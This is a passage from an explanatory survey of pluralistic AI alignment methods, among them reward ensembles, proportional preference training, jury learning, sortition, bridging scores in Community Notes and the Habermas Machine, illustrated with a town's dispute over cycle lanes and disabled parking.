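|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 88.9% | 49.5% | 20.8% |
| Unrelated words | 89.4% | 55.2% | 22.0% |
| Fan fiction | 88.5% | 53.4% | 39.9% |

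The models rarely wrote anything outside the human range. At the higher temperature, 92% to 97% of their texts fell within it, compared with 90% to 93% of the texts in the second human set. The models kept to the middle of the range, and the gap between them and people was largest at its edges. In fan fiction, they more often missed passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books or with fragmentary prose. Larger models had no consistent advantage, and when the output of several models was pooled, each additional model added less.

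The exact percentages depend on the radius, which is how close a text had to be to count as reached. For uses of objects, models reached 21% to 60% as many human texts as other people did across all the settings tested. Coverage doesn't measure whether models write each kind of text as often as people do. A model could reach every human passage and still set nine-tenths of its output in Hogwarts classrooms. High coverage is necessary for distributional pluralism in open-ended writing, but it isn't sufficient. Fan fiction may also be a poor guide to how models handle political opinions.

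### Matching people's choices pair by pair

To train for distributional pluralism, a developer needs to know how views are distributed, and often has only comparisons between pairs of answers, with no record of who made them. Halpern and colleagues work from these alone. They replace the single reward model with an ensemble, which is a set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. Each function scores every answer in its own way. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. The error is

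average over pairs of (ensemble's share − people's share)²

A single reward function always ranks one answer above the other, so it implies that either 0% or 100% of people prefer a given answer. For the town's ten pairs of answers, the best single function ranks each pair as the supporters do and has an error of 0.129. An ensemble with one function for each group, weighted 55%, 35% and 10%, has an error of zero. The developer can train a separate language model on each function. Sampling among these models by weight gives distributional pluralism, letting the user choose one gives steerable pluralism, and showing or combining all their answers gives something close to an Overton answer.

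Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble can be computationally intractable, even if we know exactly how people divide on every pair. But Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can come close. The number of functions needed to reach an average error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In practice, they add one function at a time, training each on the remaining error. They report that these ensembles had lower errors than the best possible single reward function.

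The average error can be small even when some people are left out. Suppose the town's developer uses only two functions, with the supporters' ranking weighted at 60% and the opponents' at 40%. The error falls from 0.129 to about 0.005, but the two resulting models would write For 60% of the time, Against 40% of the time, and never Access. The third function would reduce the average error so little that a developer might not bother to train it.

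Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove "outliers", meaning functions that disagree with the population unusually often, without much loss of calibration. Their aim is to avoid training a model on views that most people would strongly reject. But the measure counts disagreements regardless of their subject, so a group can score badly without holding extreme views. In the town, the disabled residents only need parking spaces, yet their ranking disagrees with a randomly chosen person on 61.5% of pairs, compared with 32.5% for the best possible ranking. The theorem covers cutoffs of at least twice the best score, so even the strictest, 65%, would keep their ranking, but only narrowly.

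The comparisons also can't show who the groups are. Infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same pairwise shares, so a function in the ensemble needn't correspond to any real community. Developers would need to check a function with residents before labeling it "the residents' model" and offering it to users as a perspective.

### Proportional shares from comparisons alone

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use the same kind of data to directly set how often a model gives each answer. Under their principle, *population-proportional alignment*, if a share w of people rank an answer first, the model should give that answer at least α × w of the time, where α is as close to 1 as possible. Ordinary preference training, without a penalty for departing from the starting model, does not guarantee this. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another,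 it produces the first every time.

Pairwise comparisons don't show how many people rank an answer first, but they set a limit. Anyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to each rival, so the share of first choices can't exceed the answer's worst result against any rival. Call this limit u. Kim and colleagues give each answer a frequency in proportion to it:

frequency of an answer = its u / the sum of all the u values

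| Answer | Worst result against a rival (u) | Share of first choices | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 55% | 55% | 35.5% |
| Compromise | 45% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Against | 35% | 35% | 22.6% |
| All Views | 10% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Access | 10% | 10% | 6.5% |

The limits add up to 155%, so each group's favorite appears about 65% as often as its share of first choices would require (1/1.55). Compromise and All Views appear the rest of the time. Nobody ranks either first, but the comparisons can't show that. Compared with exact proportions, this happens to raise expected approval in the two main camps, from 59% to 64% among supporters and from 43% to 54% among opponents. Approval falls slightly among disabled residents, from 36% to 34%. All three groups would still prefer to get All Views every time.

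The method limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. If the supporters coordinated, they could raise the frequency of "For" to at most 55%, their true share of the town. Under an ordinary reward model, they could make "For" the top-scoring answer, and the language model might then write little else.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule because an answer that beats every rival in a majority vote, as For does, must appear every time under majority rule but can't under proportionality. Kim and colleagues add a setting, β, that moves between the two by multiplying each u by e^(βu) before calculating the frequencies. At β = 0, the town gets the frequencies in the table. At β = 10, For rises to 72% and Access falls to about one answer in 700.

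They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Standard preference training recommended movies that people preferred to a random one 78% of the time, but at least one group's favorite never appeared. The proportional method at β = 0 lowered the win rate to 60%, but every group's favorite appeared at least 49% as often as its share required. When they trained a small language model on simulated preferences among ten colors, this minimum was only 9%. On ordinary instructions, with GPT-4.1 standing in for the raters, the proportional method and direct preference optimization had similar win rates. On proportionality, the proportional method scored 50% and direct preference optimization 38% when the simulated groups differed over style, but the scores were 14% and 13% when the groups differed over the level of expertise they wanted.

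### Assistance, simulation and forecasting

Steerable pluralism is mainly useful for assistance, when someone wants help from a particular point of view. It handles differences of taste very well, since one reader can get a 50-word answer and another a 350-word one. It can settle an ambiguous request once the user says which meaning they intended. It also suits conflicts of values, as long as the user chooses the perspective and knows it is one of several.

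Distributional pluralism is for simulation and forecasting. A researcher piloting a questionnaire needs varied individual replies, including the rare ones. A council forecasting a referendum needs only the totals, so it may do better to ask the model for percentages than to sample its answers. In both cases, the model should reproduce people's disagreements about facts, including their mistakes. If a third of residents wrongly believe that sales collapsed, a simulation that leaves them out will mispredict the vote. A model that informs the public, however, should not repeat that false claim to a third of its users.

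Conflicts of interest are harder for both targets. Steering can give each group the best case for what it needs, which is useful before a negotiation, but the three groups then have three different documents and still need one decision about the street. Proportional shares make more sense when the decision can be divided or repeated. A town with 20 similar streets could put cycle lanes on 11, keep the parking on seven and reserve spaces for disabled residents on two.

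Rating errors cause more trouble when a model gives different answers to different people or across samples than when it targets an average. A model steered to one person's past ratings learns that person's mistakes along with their preferences. When a model is trained to match a distribution of views, mistaken ratings look like minority views. If 5% of people hold a view and everyone picks the wrong one of two options 10% of the time, the view appears to have 14% support, and a model perfectly calibrated to these ratings will express it nearly three times too often.

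## What changes when a developer chooses the jury?

A distributional model weights each group by its size, regardless of how much the question affects that group. In jury learning, the developer sets the weights by assigning seats on a simulated jury.

### How a simulated jury reaches a verdict

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, designed the method for classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories such as toxic and non-toxic comments. Developers usually train a classifier on several people's labels for each comment and settle disagreements by majority vote, so the largest group's view wins. Jury learning replaces the vote with four steps:

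1. A model learns from each rater's past ratings to predict how that person would rate something new.
2. The developer specifies the jury, which has 12 seats by default. A seat can be for a woman, for example, or for a Black conservative.
3. The program draws raters at random to fill the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this 100 times with fresh draws.
4. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages.

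The model in the first step resembles the systems that recommend films. It combines numerical descriptions of the comment, the rater, and each group the rater belongs to. The group descriptions help when a rater has left few ratings, and the individual description accounts for how the rater differs from those groups. A film recommender can also use other viewers' ratings of the same film, but this model has to predict ratings for comments that nobody has rated.

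The program draws many juries because a single one is a small sample. If the town drew juries of seven supporters, four opponents and one disabled resident, approval of Compromise would average about 70% over many juries, but any one jury would typically be about 12 points off. Repeated draws also show when the outcome depends partly on who was picked, as when 85 of 100 juries call a comment toxic and 15 don't.

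Gordon and colleagues borrowed only two features of a real jury: a group decides, and someone selects its members. The simulated jurors don't deliberate, so they can't change each other's minds.

### The toxicity experiment

The team tested jury learning on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The raters had also stated their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed on whether it was toxic 35.9% of the time.

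The table compares jury learning with an ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction per comment. It shows how far, on average, the predictions were from each person's rating of comments that were new to the model.

| Raters | Error of ordinary classifier | Error of jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
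| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The ordinary classifier was least accurate for Black raters, and jury learning removed most of that gap. A version given raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, only 0.09 lower than the ordinary classifier's. Adding raters' identities reduced the error by another 0.20. Jury learning also predicted the average ratings of 550 actual ten-person panels better than the ordinary classifier did, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41.

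Next, the team asked 18 moderators of online communities, all under 35, to each compose a jury for an imaginary platform, and analyzed 16 of the juries. Compared with the original raters, who were 74% White, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members, who were very rare in the original data. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments had targeted.

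Replacing the ordinary classifier with a moderator's jury changed the verdict on 13.6% of comments on average. Raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on these comments, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

Gordon and colleagues attribute the changed verdicts to the juries' diversity, but they also changed the prediction method. Some verdicts would probably have changed even with a jury that mirrored the dataset's raters, because jury learning also predicts those raters' ratings differently. Running the same model with such a jury would have separated the two effects.

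### How seats change the answer in the town

The town can use the same idea to choose among its five answers. The table shows each answer's average approval on three possible juries, assuming jurors approve at the same rates as their groups.

| Answer | 7 supporters, 4 opponents, 1 disabled resident | 4 of each | 9 supporters, 2 opponents, 1 disabled resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 60% | 38% | 74% |
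| Against | 43% | 55% | 28% |
| Compromise | 70% | 57% | 70% |
| All Views | 65% | 67% | 65% |
| Access | 39% | 55% | 37% |

The 7–4–1 jury has about the same mix of groups as the town, so it picks Compromise, which also has the highest approval among all 100 residents. A proportional jury adds little to an ordinary average unless the people who supplied the ratings were unrepresentative. The jury with four members from each group picks All Views, because disabled residents now have a third of the seats instead of a twelfth. A developer who favored the lanes could get the jury to pick For by seating nine supporters.

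Gordon and colleagues' software can also search for a *counterfactual jury*, the smallest change in the seats that would reverse a verdict. Starting from 7–4–1, giving the disabled residents a second seat produces a tie between Compromise and All Views. With a third seat, All Views wins, and the smallest change that produces this result takes one seat from each camp. A resident who objects to the verdict can therefore see how much it depended on how the seats were allocated.

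The groups that hold seats can also vary with the subject. In an example from Gordon and colleagues, members of a news-sharing site agree to reserve four of the 12 seats for whichever group an article concerns. The town might reserve four for disabled residents when a question involves parking and four for parents when it involves the school run. Someone then has to decide what each question is about, and that decision is easy to dispute when the same street is used for both parking and the school run.

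### From averages to the worst-off juror

Sorensen and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in 2024 by proposing *jury-pluralistic benchmarks*, in which each juror scores a model's answer and a welfare function combines the scores into one number. One family of welfare functions they suggest matches the p-means of Blair and colleagues, applied to individual jurors instead of two sides. The developer sets α, which equals 1 − p, so α = 0 gives the ordinary average and a higher α gives low scores more weight.

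Changing α can change the winner, just as changing the seats can. Suppose the town keeps its 7–4–1 jury and gives each juror their group's approval rate as a score. At α = 1, Compromise still leads All Views by 67% to 65%. At α = 2, All Views leads by 65% to 61%. As α approaches infinity, the number of seats each group has stops mattering as long as it has at least one, and the rule becomes cross-group approval with the minimum formula.

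With an ordinary average, extra seats give a group more influence but no veto. Suppose 95% of supporters, 95% of opponents and 15% of disabled residents approved of a new answer from the model. On the jury with four members of each group, it would average 68% and beat All Views, even though disabled residents hold a third of the seats. Under the minimum formula with all three groups, it would score 15% and lose to All Views, which scores 65%.

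Sorensen and colleagues warn that an average can also give fanatics too much influence, since a few extreme scores can move it. Their formula also requires comparable scores, but one juror's 80 may express no more enthusiasm than another's 60. They suggest estimating jurors' scores with separate reward models where necessary, but would ideally check the results with real people.

### Juries for language-model answers

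The main practical obstacle is data, since training a separate reward model for each potential juror requires many ratings from that person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) needs fewer ratings per juror because it learns a small set of reward functions that all jurors share, then represents each juror with weights on those functions that add up to 1. For example, a shopkeeper in the town who cycles to work might have a weight of 0.6 on a function that favors the lanes and 0.4 on one that favors parking. The method learns the functions and weights together from people's choices between answers. Later stages filter democratically and adapt the jury.

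*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a model that predicts individual ratings at least as well as jury learning does and trains about twice as fast.

In this field, "jury" now also means a panel of language models that grade another model's output. The system in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) picks the models it predicts will be most reliable for each text. That makes sense for checking whether a summary is faithful to its source, but these jurors don't represent anyone, so the panel can't settle whose view of the cycle lanes should count.

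### Can a program predict a juror from a description?

A developer may want a juror with certain characteristics but have no ratings from anyone who fits. Gordon and colleagues' software does not fill a seat when a group has too few raters. The evidence is against predicting the missing juror's views from age, gender, race and education, though doing so would be cheaper.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, made by 2,614 people. When the training data included a rater's earlier ratings, adding demographic details improved the model's predictions a little. Adding an ID number for the rater improved them much more, and demographics added almost nothing beyond the ID. Neither helped noticeably for raters who were not in the training data. The small gain from demographics came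 mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique and therefore identified them as an ID would.

This fits Gordon and colleagues' finding that most of their model's improvement came from identifying the individual rater. They tested the model on new comments, but individual identity could help only with raters who were already in its training data. Their results therefore support juries of people who have rated many items rather than juries of demographic profiles.

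A language model told to judge as a juror from a particular group can match that group's judgments less closely than a model given no description. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with human raters from different groups. Without a profile, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters. When the researchers told instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, to judge offensiveness as a Black rater, the models' match with Black raters' judgments fell by 0.074 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

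The instruction-tuned models seem to have exaggerated the differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but a Black profile raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet a female profile raised the scores by 0.039. Models without instruction tuning moved closer to every group's ratings, on average, when given that group's profile, but developers normally use instruction-tuned models as judges.

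Such errors can change the verdict. Suppose a model predicts that every disabled resident would approve of Against because it keeps the parking, when only 60% do. On the jury with four of each, Against's predicted average would rise from 55% to 68%, just ahead of All Views. The extra seats for disabled residents would then have produced an answer that most of them like less than All Views.

Errors can cancel out in a jury's average, as they can in a distributional match, so Wu and Bodhwani suggest testing whether a model also reproduces how often pairs of raters disagree. A model whose simulated disabled residents always agreed with each other would fail that test.

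### Choosing jurors by lot

A developer who chooses the jury can be accused of choosing the verdict. Organizers of citizens' assemblies address a similar accusation by selecting members by lottery (sortition), usually with quotas so that the assembly resembles the public.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) drew a panel of 145 by lottery from 1,394 people who had rated answers for PRISM. The panel had to meet quotas for seven characteristics, including age, religion and education, set to match the US adult population. Among all lotteries that meet the quotas, they used the one that makes the lowest chance of selection for any person as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. They trained one model only on the panel's preferences and another on everyone's preferences, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn.

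GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions based on the public constitution from *Collective Constitutional AI*. Against a model trained on all the raters equally, the panel's model won 61.8% of the time and the weighted model won 52.0%.

That difference is puzzling, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted model's training objective is the average of the objectives for all the panels the lottery could draw. If better representation explained the gain, the two models should have improved by similar amounts. The main experiment used only one panel, so the result may have been luck. The panel's model was also trained on each of its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the models trained on all 57,750 used each about twice. The panel's model still did better when the team shortened its training, but a test with several panels would be more convincing. Only 56 of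 the 145 panelists took part from the United States, and no person judged the answers.

A lottery stops the developer from picking sympathetic individuals, but someone still chooses the quotas. If the town drew 12 residents without a quota for disability, the jury would have a 26% chance of including no disabled residents and about a 10% chance of including the three needed for All Views to win. A proportional quota would guarantee disabled residents about one seat. To give them four, the town would need to argue that people who could lose access to their homes deserve more say than their share of the population would give them. It could make that decision publicly and still fill the four seats by lot.

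### Who answers for the choice?

Cross-group approval involves a similar choice, but it is harder to see because it lies in how people are divided into groups. A resident who reads "four of each" can object to the number. Under cross-group approval, she would have to find out which groups were used in the score, and perhaps how an algorithm had formed them. But if disabled residents were one of those groups, she would be better protected, because the other groups could not outvote hers.

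Gordon and colleagues want organizations to publish their juries and let anyone try out different ones. They compare this to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American trial objects that the other side has removed a juror for an impermissible reason, such as race. A judge rules on that objection, but a developer can reject a complaint about a simulated jury unless users or a regulator have some say in who sits on it.

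Organizations could also use the jury to avoid blame. A platform could tell an angry user that a diverse jury had removed her post, even though the platform chose the jury's composition, decided which posts to send to it and could have overruled the verdict. Gordon and colleagues insist that the organization remains responsible for its classifier's decisions.

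## When does cross-group approval suppress minority views?

Cross-group approval protects a small group only if the score treats it as a separate group. The table shows the scores of Compromise and All Views under different groupings of the ten disabled residents. Of these residents, 20% approve of Compromise and 70% of All Views.

| Treatment of the disabled residents | Product: Compromise | Product: All Views | Minimum: Compromise | Minimum: All Views |
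|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Split evenly between the two camps | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Merged with supporters | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Merged with opponents | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| A group of their own | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

If the developer leaves the residents out, their votes have no effect, and Compromise wins easily. This can happen on a platform like Remesh, where the organizers name the groups in advance and may overlook the residents.

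If the developer or an algorithm merges the disabled residents with a larger group, their votes count but are diluted by the larger group's. Compromise still wins unless they are merged with opponents and the formula is the minimum. In that case All Views wins, because the disabled residents pull the merged group's approval of Compromise just below the 65% that All Views has among supporters. With seven disabled residents instead of ten, Compromise would win here too. Both formulas pick All Views only when the disabled residents are a group of their own.

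An algorithm that forms groups from votes could easily put the minority in the same group as its opponents, since most of the minority approve of Against. Polis, for example, maps people along the two directions in which votes vary most, and a disagreement that separates ten people from the other 90 adds little to the overall variation.

Giving people with minority views their own group may not protect those views if the score weights groups by size. With all three groups in the p-mean, Compromise leads All Views 0.695 to 0.655 at p = 1. All Views leads when low approval rates count for more, for example 0.655 to 0.588 at p = −1.

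### Claims that larger groups reject

Access, the disabled residents' favorite, doesn't win in any of these cases because only 30% of supporters and 40% of opponents approve of it. A recognized minority can hold back an answer it dislikes, but it can't promote one that the other groups dislike.

The minimum can even reward a model for shortening the minority's case. Suppose the model cuts the disabled residents' part of All Views to one sentence. Approval rises from 65% to 72% in the two camps, which find the shorter answer easier to read, and falls from 70% to 66% among disabled residents. The minimum rises from 65% to 66%, so training would favor the shorter answer.

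A bland answer can have the same effect. Suppose the model writes only that the town should find a solution that is safe and fair for everyone, and 80% of each group approves. This answer would beat all the others under every formula and every partition in the table. A reader wouldn't learn from it that the disabled residents need to park at their doors, even though nobody has overruled them.

Evidence from real conversations is mixed on whether bland statements win. Blair and colleagues scored 54 comments from a Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage. The top comment by pairwise disagreement called the policy "a good if imperfect start" on income inequality and had 72% approval. The p-mean at its minimum setting ranked a blunter comment higher, which said that no business should pay less than a livable wage and had 63% approval. Ambiguous comments had no significant advantage in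 the earlier test on four Polis conversations. A language model might still learn to write bland answers, because it can try thousands of wordings and keep whatever raises the score.

Giving platitudes less weight, as Blair and colleagues suggest, would only reduce their influence on how participants are grouped, so a bland comment could still rank first.

### When few members of a group rate anything

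People who rate very little tend to look like moderates. Polis, as Blair and colleagues reproduced it, fills in missing votes with averages. A resident who voted only on comments about parking would therefore look average on everything else, and Polis would place her closer to the middle of the map than she belongs. It also leaves anyone with fewer than seven votes out of the grouping.

Community Notes has a similar problem, because its algorithm makes it harder to recognize a group whose members rarely rate notes. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) plotted the viewpoints that the algorithm had assigned to 1.07 million raters. The distribution appeared to have one peak because the algorithm penalizes large viewpoint values, which had pulled raters with few ratings towards the center.

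*Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) analyzed all public notes and ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that a small group of very active users supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings. These users were selective about what they rated and much more politically polarized than other users. A minority can therefore have too much influence as well as too little, depending on how much time its members have to rate notes.

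Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the algorithm on simulated ratings from honest raters. They had created the notes, so they knew which ones were helpful. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In larger simulations, where each rater saw only some of the notes, as on the real platform, it withheld more than 40% under every condition tested, and more than 80% when raters differed widely in how lenient they were.

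The larger simulations also had more varied notes, so missing ratings may not explain the whole difference. But a note can receive a verdict of "not enough support" because it has too few ratings rather than because raters object to it.

### A veto for every recognized group

Recognizing more groups creates the opposite danger, that a tiny group can impose its preferred answer. If the town adds a fourth group of three people who approve only of Against, every other answer has a minimum approval rate of zero. Against then wins with a score of 0.10, its approval rate among supporters, even though fewer than half of the residents approve of it. The imaginary votes that Polis adds to each group would weaken this veto, because three disapprovals would count as 20% approval instead of zero. All Views would then narrowly win under the product.

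A group can also use its veto strategically. If the disabled residents pretended to disapprove of everything except Access, Access would win under the minimum rule with a score of 0.30. Supporters could make For win in the same way, with a score of 0.10. If two groups tried this at once, every answer would score zero and the developer would learn nothing from the scores. A minority loses this veto if an algorithm merges it with a larger group. When the disabled residents are grouped with opponents, they could lower Compromise's approval in that group only from 63% to 58% by unanimously rejecting it.

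Truong and colleagues found that a small share of raters could also block notes on Community Notes, even though it doesn't give groups a formal veto. They added raters who marked down any note that seemed helpful enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. These raters acted independently and had no common political aim.

The filter drops raters who often disagree with the provisional verdicts, and it removed most of the saboteurs while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they could shift the verdicts, so their ratings no longer looked unusual and the filter stopped catching them. The simulated raters followed the algorithm's model of rater behavior, and real raters may not, so 12% is a rough guide at best.

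### What happens to contested notes

The most detailed evidence from real use comes from *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), which analyzed almost 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings from before March 2025. Of the notes written to flag a post as misleading, 12% appeared publicly, 3% were judged unhelpful by raters, and 85% never received enough ratings from people with different viewpoints to get a verdict.

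Notes about elections appeared less often than notes in general during the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes that appeared | All notes that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation appeared. *Two Fault Lines* also found that notes about fraud easily won support from both sides, while notes about elections and Gaza seldom did.

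Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that Community Notes leaves polarizing posts under-moderated by design, whether or not the notes are factual. The design is surely part of the explanation, since a note needs support from both sides to appear. But they didn't check the accuracy of the election notes that stayed hidden, and some may have been bad. People may write more careless notes during an election campaign.

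Fact-checkers' verdicts offer a partial check. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* examined 894 posts that professionals in 22 countries had found false or misleading around the 2024 European elections. Only 11.7% carried a note or another warning label. Their posters or the platform had removed another 19.5%, and 68.8% showed no sign of action. These figures don't show how many of the posts had an accurate note waiting for ratings. Truong and colleagues cite another study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed one.

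The share of notes that appear fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to Truong and colleagues. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think-tank study of the seven months to March 2026, reports 8.9% for notes written by people and 18.0% for those written by 24 AI accounts. Most notes of both kinds never got enough ratings for a verdict. The AI accounts may have written better notes or picked easier subjects, and we can't tell which from the overall rates alone.

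Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether the algorithm's single scale of viewpoints makes sense outside the United States, where Twitter developed it. They estimated the politics of X accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament each account followed. They used each account's position on its country's main political divide to predict which side of the scale notes on its posts would fall on. Accuracy averaged 0.81 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Japan and Brazil, the scale also reflected attitudes to elites.

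The scale therefore captures the main divide in each country, which helps in finding notes that bridge it. It is less helpful to a minority whose objections cut across that divide. If disabled people on the left and right both disliked a note, their positions on the scale couldn't explain why, so the model would lower the note's helpfulness score, but only roughly in proportion to their share of the ratings, as an ordinary average would.

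Some evidence is more favorable to bridging. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compared contributors and notes before and after March 2022, when bridging replaced the previous rule. Both became less ideologically divided, while the estimated quality of the notes stayed the same. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data, reports that people across the political spectrum widely trust Community Notes. The lower polarization is hard to interpret because contributors may have learned to write fairer notes, or those with contested things to say may have stopped writing them.

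The contributor rules discourage dissent. Before writing notes, a person must rate at least five notes in line with each note's eventual verdict. Someone who sincerely disagrees with most verdicts will find it hard to qualify.

This evidence shows that a bridging score withholds contested material far more often than uncontested material, and a small group's claims may well be contested. But it doesn't directly measure minority suppression, because Republicans and Democrats are both large groups, and each can block the other's notes.

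A language model also differs from Community Notes in ways that could reduce or worsen suppression. A developer can avoid the shortage of ratings by paying people from each group to rate every answer. A model can also put several views into one answer, which worked fairly well in PARETO. But a model normally has to write something, whereas Community Notes can leave a post without a note. If training steers the model away from a contested claim, it will write a safer answer instead, and the user won't know that anything is missing. Hidden notes at least remain in a public dataset, where researchers can count them.

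### Minority critiques in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is closer to the case of a language model, because a model writes the statements that people judge. Tessler and colleagues presented it in *Science* in 2024 as a way to help groups find common ground. Participants write their opinions on a question, and the system drafts a statement for the whole group. The participants then criticize the draft, and the system revises it.

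*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system chooses a statement. A language model writes 16 candidates, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The Schulze rule, a voting procedure, picks a winner from these predicted rankings. The system repeats this until it has four winners. The participants then rank those four themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the final statement from their rankings.

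According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), participants approved of the AI mediator's statements more than those of human mediators and ended up less divided. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to each side's size. After participants critiqued them, the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its share of the group. This may be because people in the minority had more to criticize in the first draft and so asked for more changes.

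This is encouraging, but the measure has limits. Tessler and colleagues divided each group into people who agreed and people who disagreed with a position. They then converted the participants' opinions and the winning statement into numerical representations of their meaning, and used these to estimate how much each opinion contributed to the statement. But a statement can resemble someone's opinion in wording and subject without winning that person's approval. Because the test had only two sides, it also couldn't show what happens to a third group like the disabled residents.

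Chooi and colleagues add that the result holds only on average, and that the Schulze rule gives minorities no guarantee. The rule must pick any answer that beats each of the others by a majority. In the town, that answer is For, which only 10% of the disabled residents approve of. A model that drafts conciliatory statements may prevent this by never offering For, but participants' protection then depends on what the model tends to draft, not on the voting rule.

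Other critics question the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of political disputes. A common theme in these critiques is that people should be able to trace how the system used their contribution and contest it, not just endorse the result. A disabled resident might endorse a statement as the best available and still want to know why it leaves out the parking space at her door.

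### Dividing people in many ways

A single partition can hide a minority, so one remedy is to use many. Blair and colleagues propose dividing people by their approval of each statement in turn and averaging the results. Nobody has to name the disabled residents as a group, because dividing people by their approval of Access partly separates those residents from everyone else.

To try this in the town, we can divide the 100 people by whether they approve of each of the five answers, one answer at a time. We assume that within a group, approving of one answer doesn't make a person more or less likely to approve of another. For each division, the table gives the lower of the two sides' approval rates.

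| People divided by approval of | Compromise | All Views |
|---|---|---|
| For | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Against | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Access | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| The other of these two answers | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.656 | 0.652 |

Compromise led by ten points under the minimum when the score counted only supporters and opponents, but it leads by less than half a point with many splits. The remedy helps, but not quite enough to change the winner. All Views would win if the pool contained one more answer that divided people as Access does.

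The disabled residents' protection thus depends on how many statements about access people have submitted, and ten people may not write many. A developer who generates the statements with a model could prompt it for more about access, but would first have to know that access matters.

Using many splits also leaves unsettled how much a united opposition should count. Pairwise disagreement does not account for how the people who disapprove are distributed, but Blair and colleagues acknowledge a rival tradition in voting theory in which a large, homogeneous group of dissatisfied people should be able to veto a proposal.

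### A veto in proportion to size

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed such a rule in 1981. His *proportional veto principle* gives every coalition the power to rule out a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, present it as a way to ensure that no minority is left with an outcome it finds untenable. If a coalition makes up a share s of the people, it can block an answer when

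share of answers that every member prefers to it > 1 − s

A coalition of 30% can therefore block an answer if its members all prefer more than 70% of the possible answers to it. The *proportional veto core* is the set of answers that no coalition can block. It is never empty when the number of answers is finite, which avoids the deadlock that the minimum can produce. Chooi and colleagues point out that the guarantee also improves on Polis and Remesh by covering every possible set of people instead of a few predefined groups.

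The core doesn't help the disabled residents in the town. Suppose everyone ranks the five answers by their own group's approval rates. The disabled residents make up 10% of the town, so to block an answer they would all have to prefer more than 90% of the answers to it. Even their least favorite has only four of the five answers above it, or 80%, so they can't block anything. Supporters and opponents together make up 90%, so they can block any answer if they all prefer the same alternative to it. Both camps prefer Compromise to All Views, so they block All Views. Compromise is the only answer in the core.

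A veto proportional to group size is too weak for a group of ten when there are only five answers. It becomes more useful when the options are everything a language model might write. Chooi and colleagues weight each kind of answer by how often the model produces it. In their example, a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. A group with 10% of the population prefers 99% of the model's output to the insult, so it can block the insult. The Schulze rule would pick the insult if even a slight majority preferred it.

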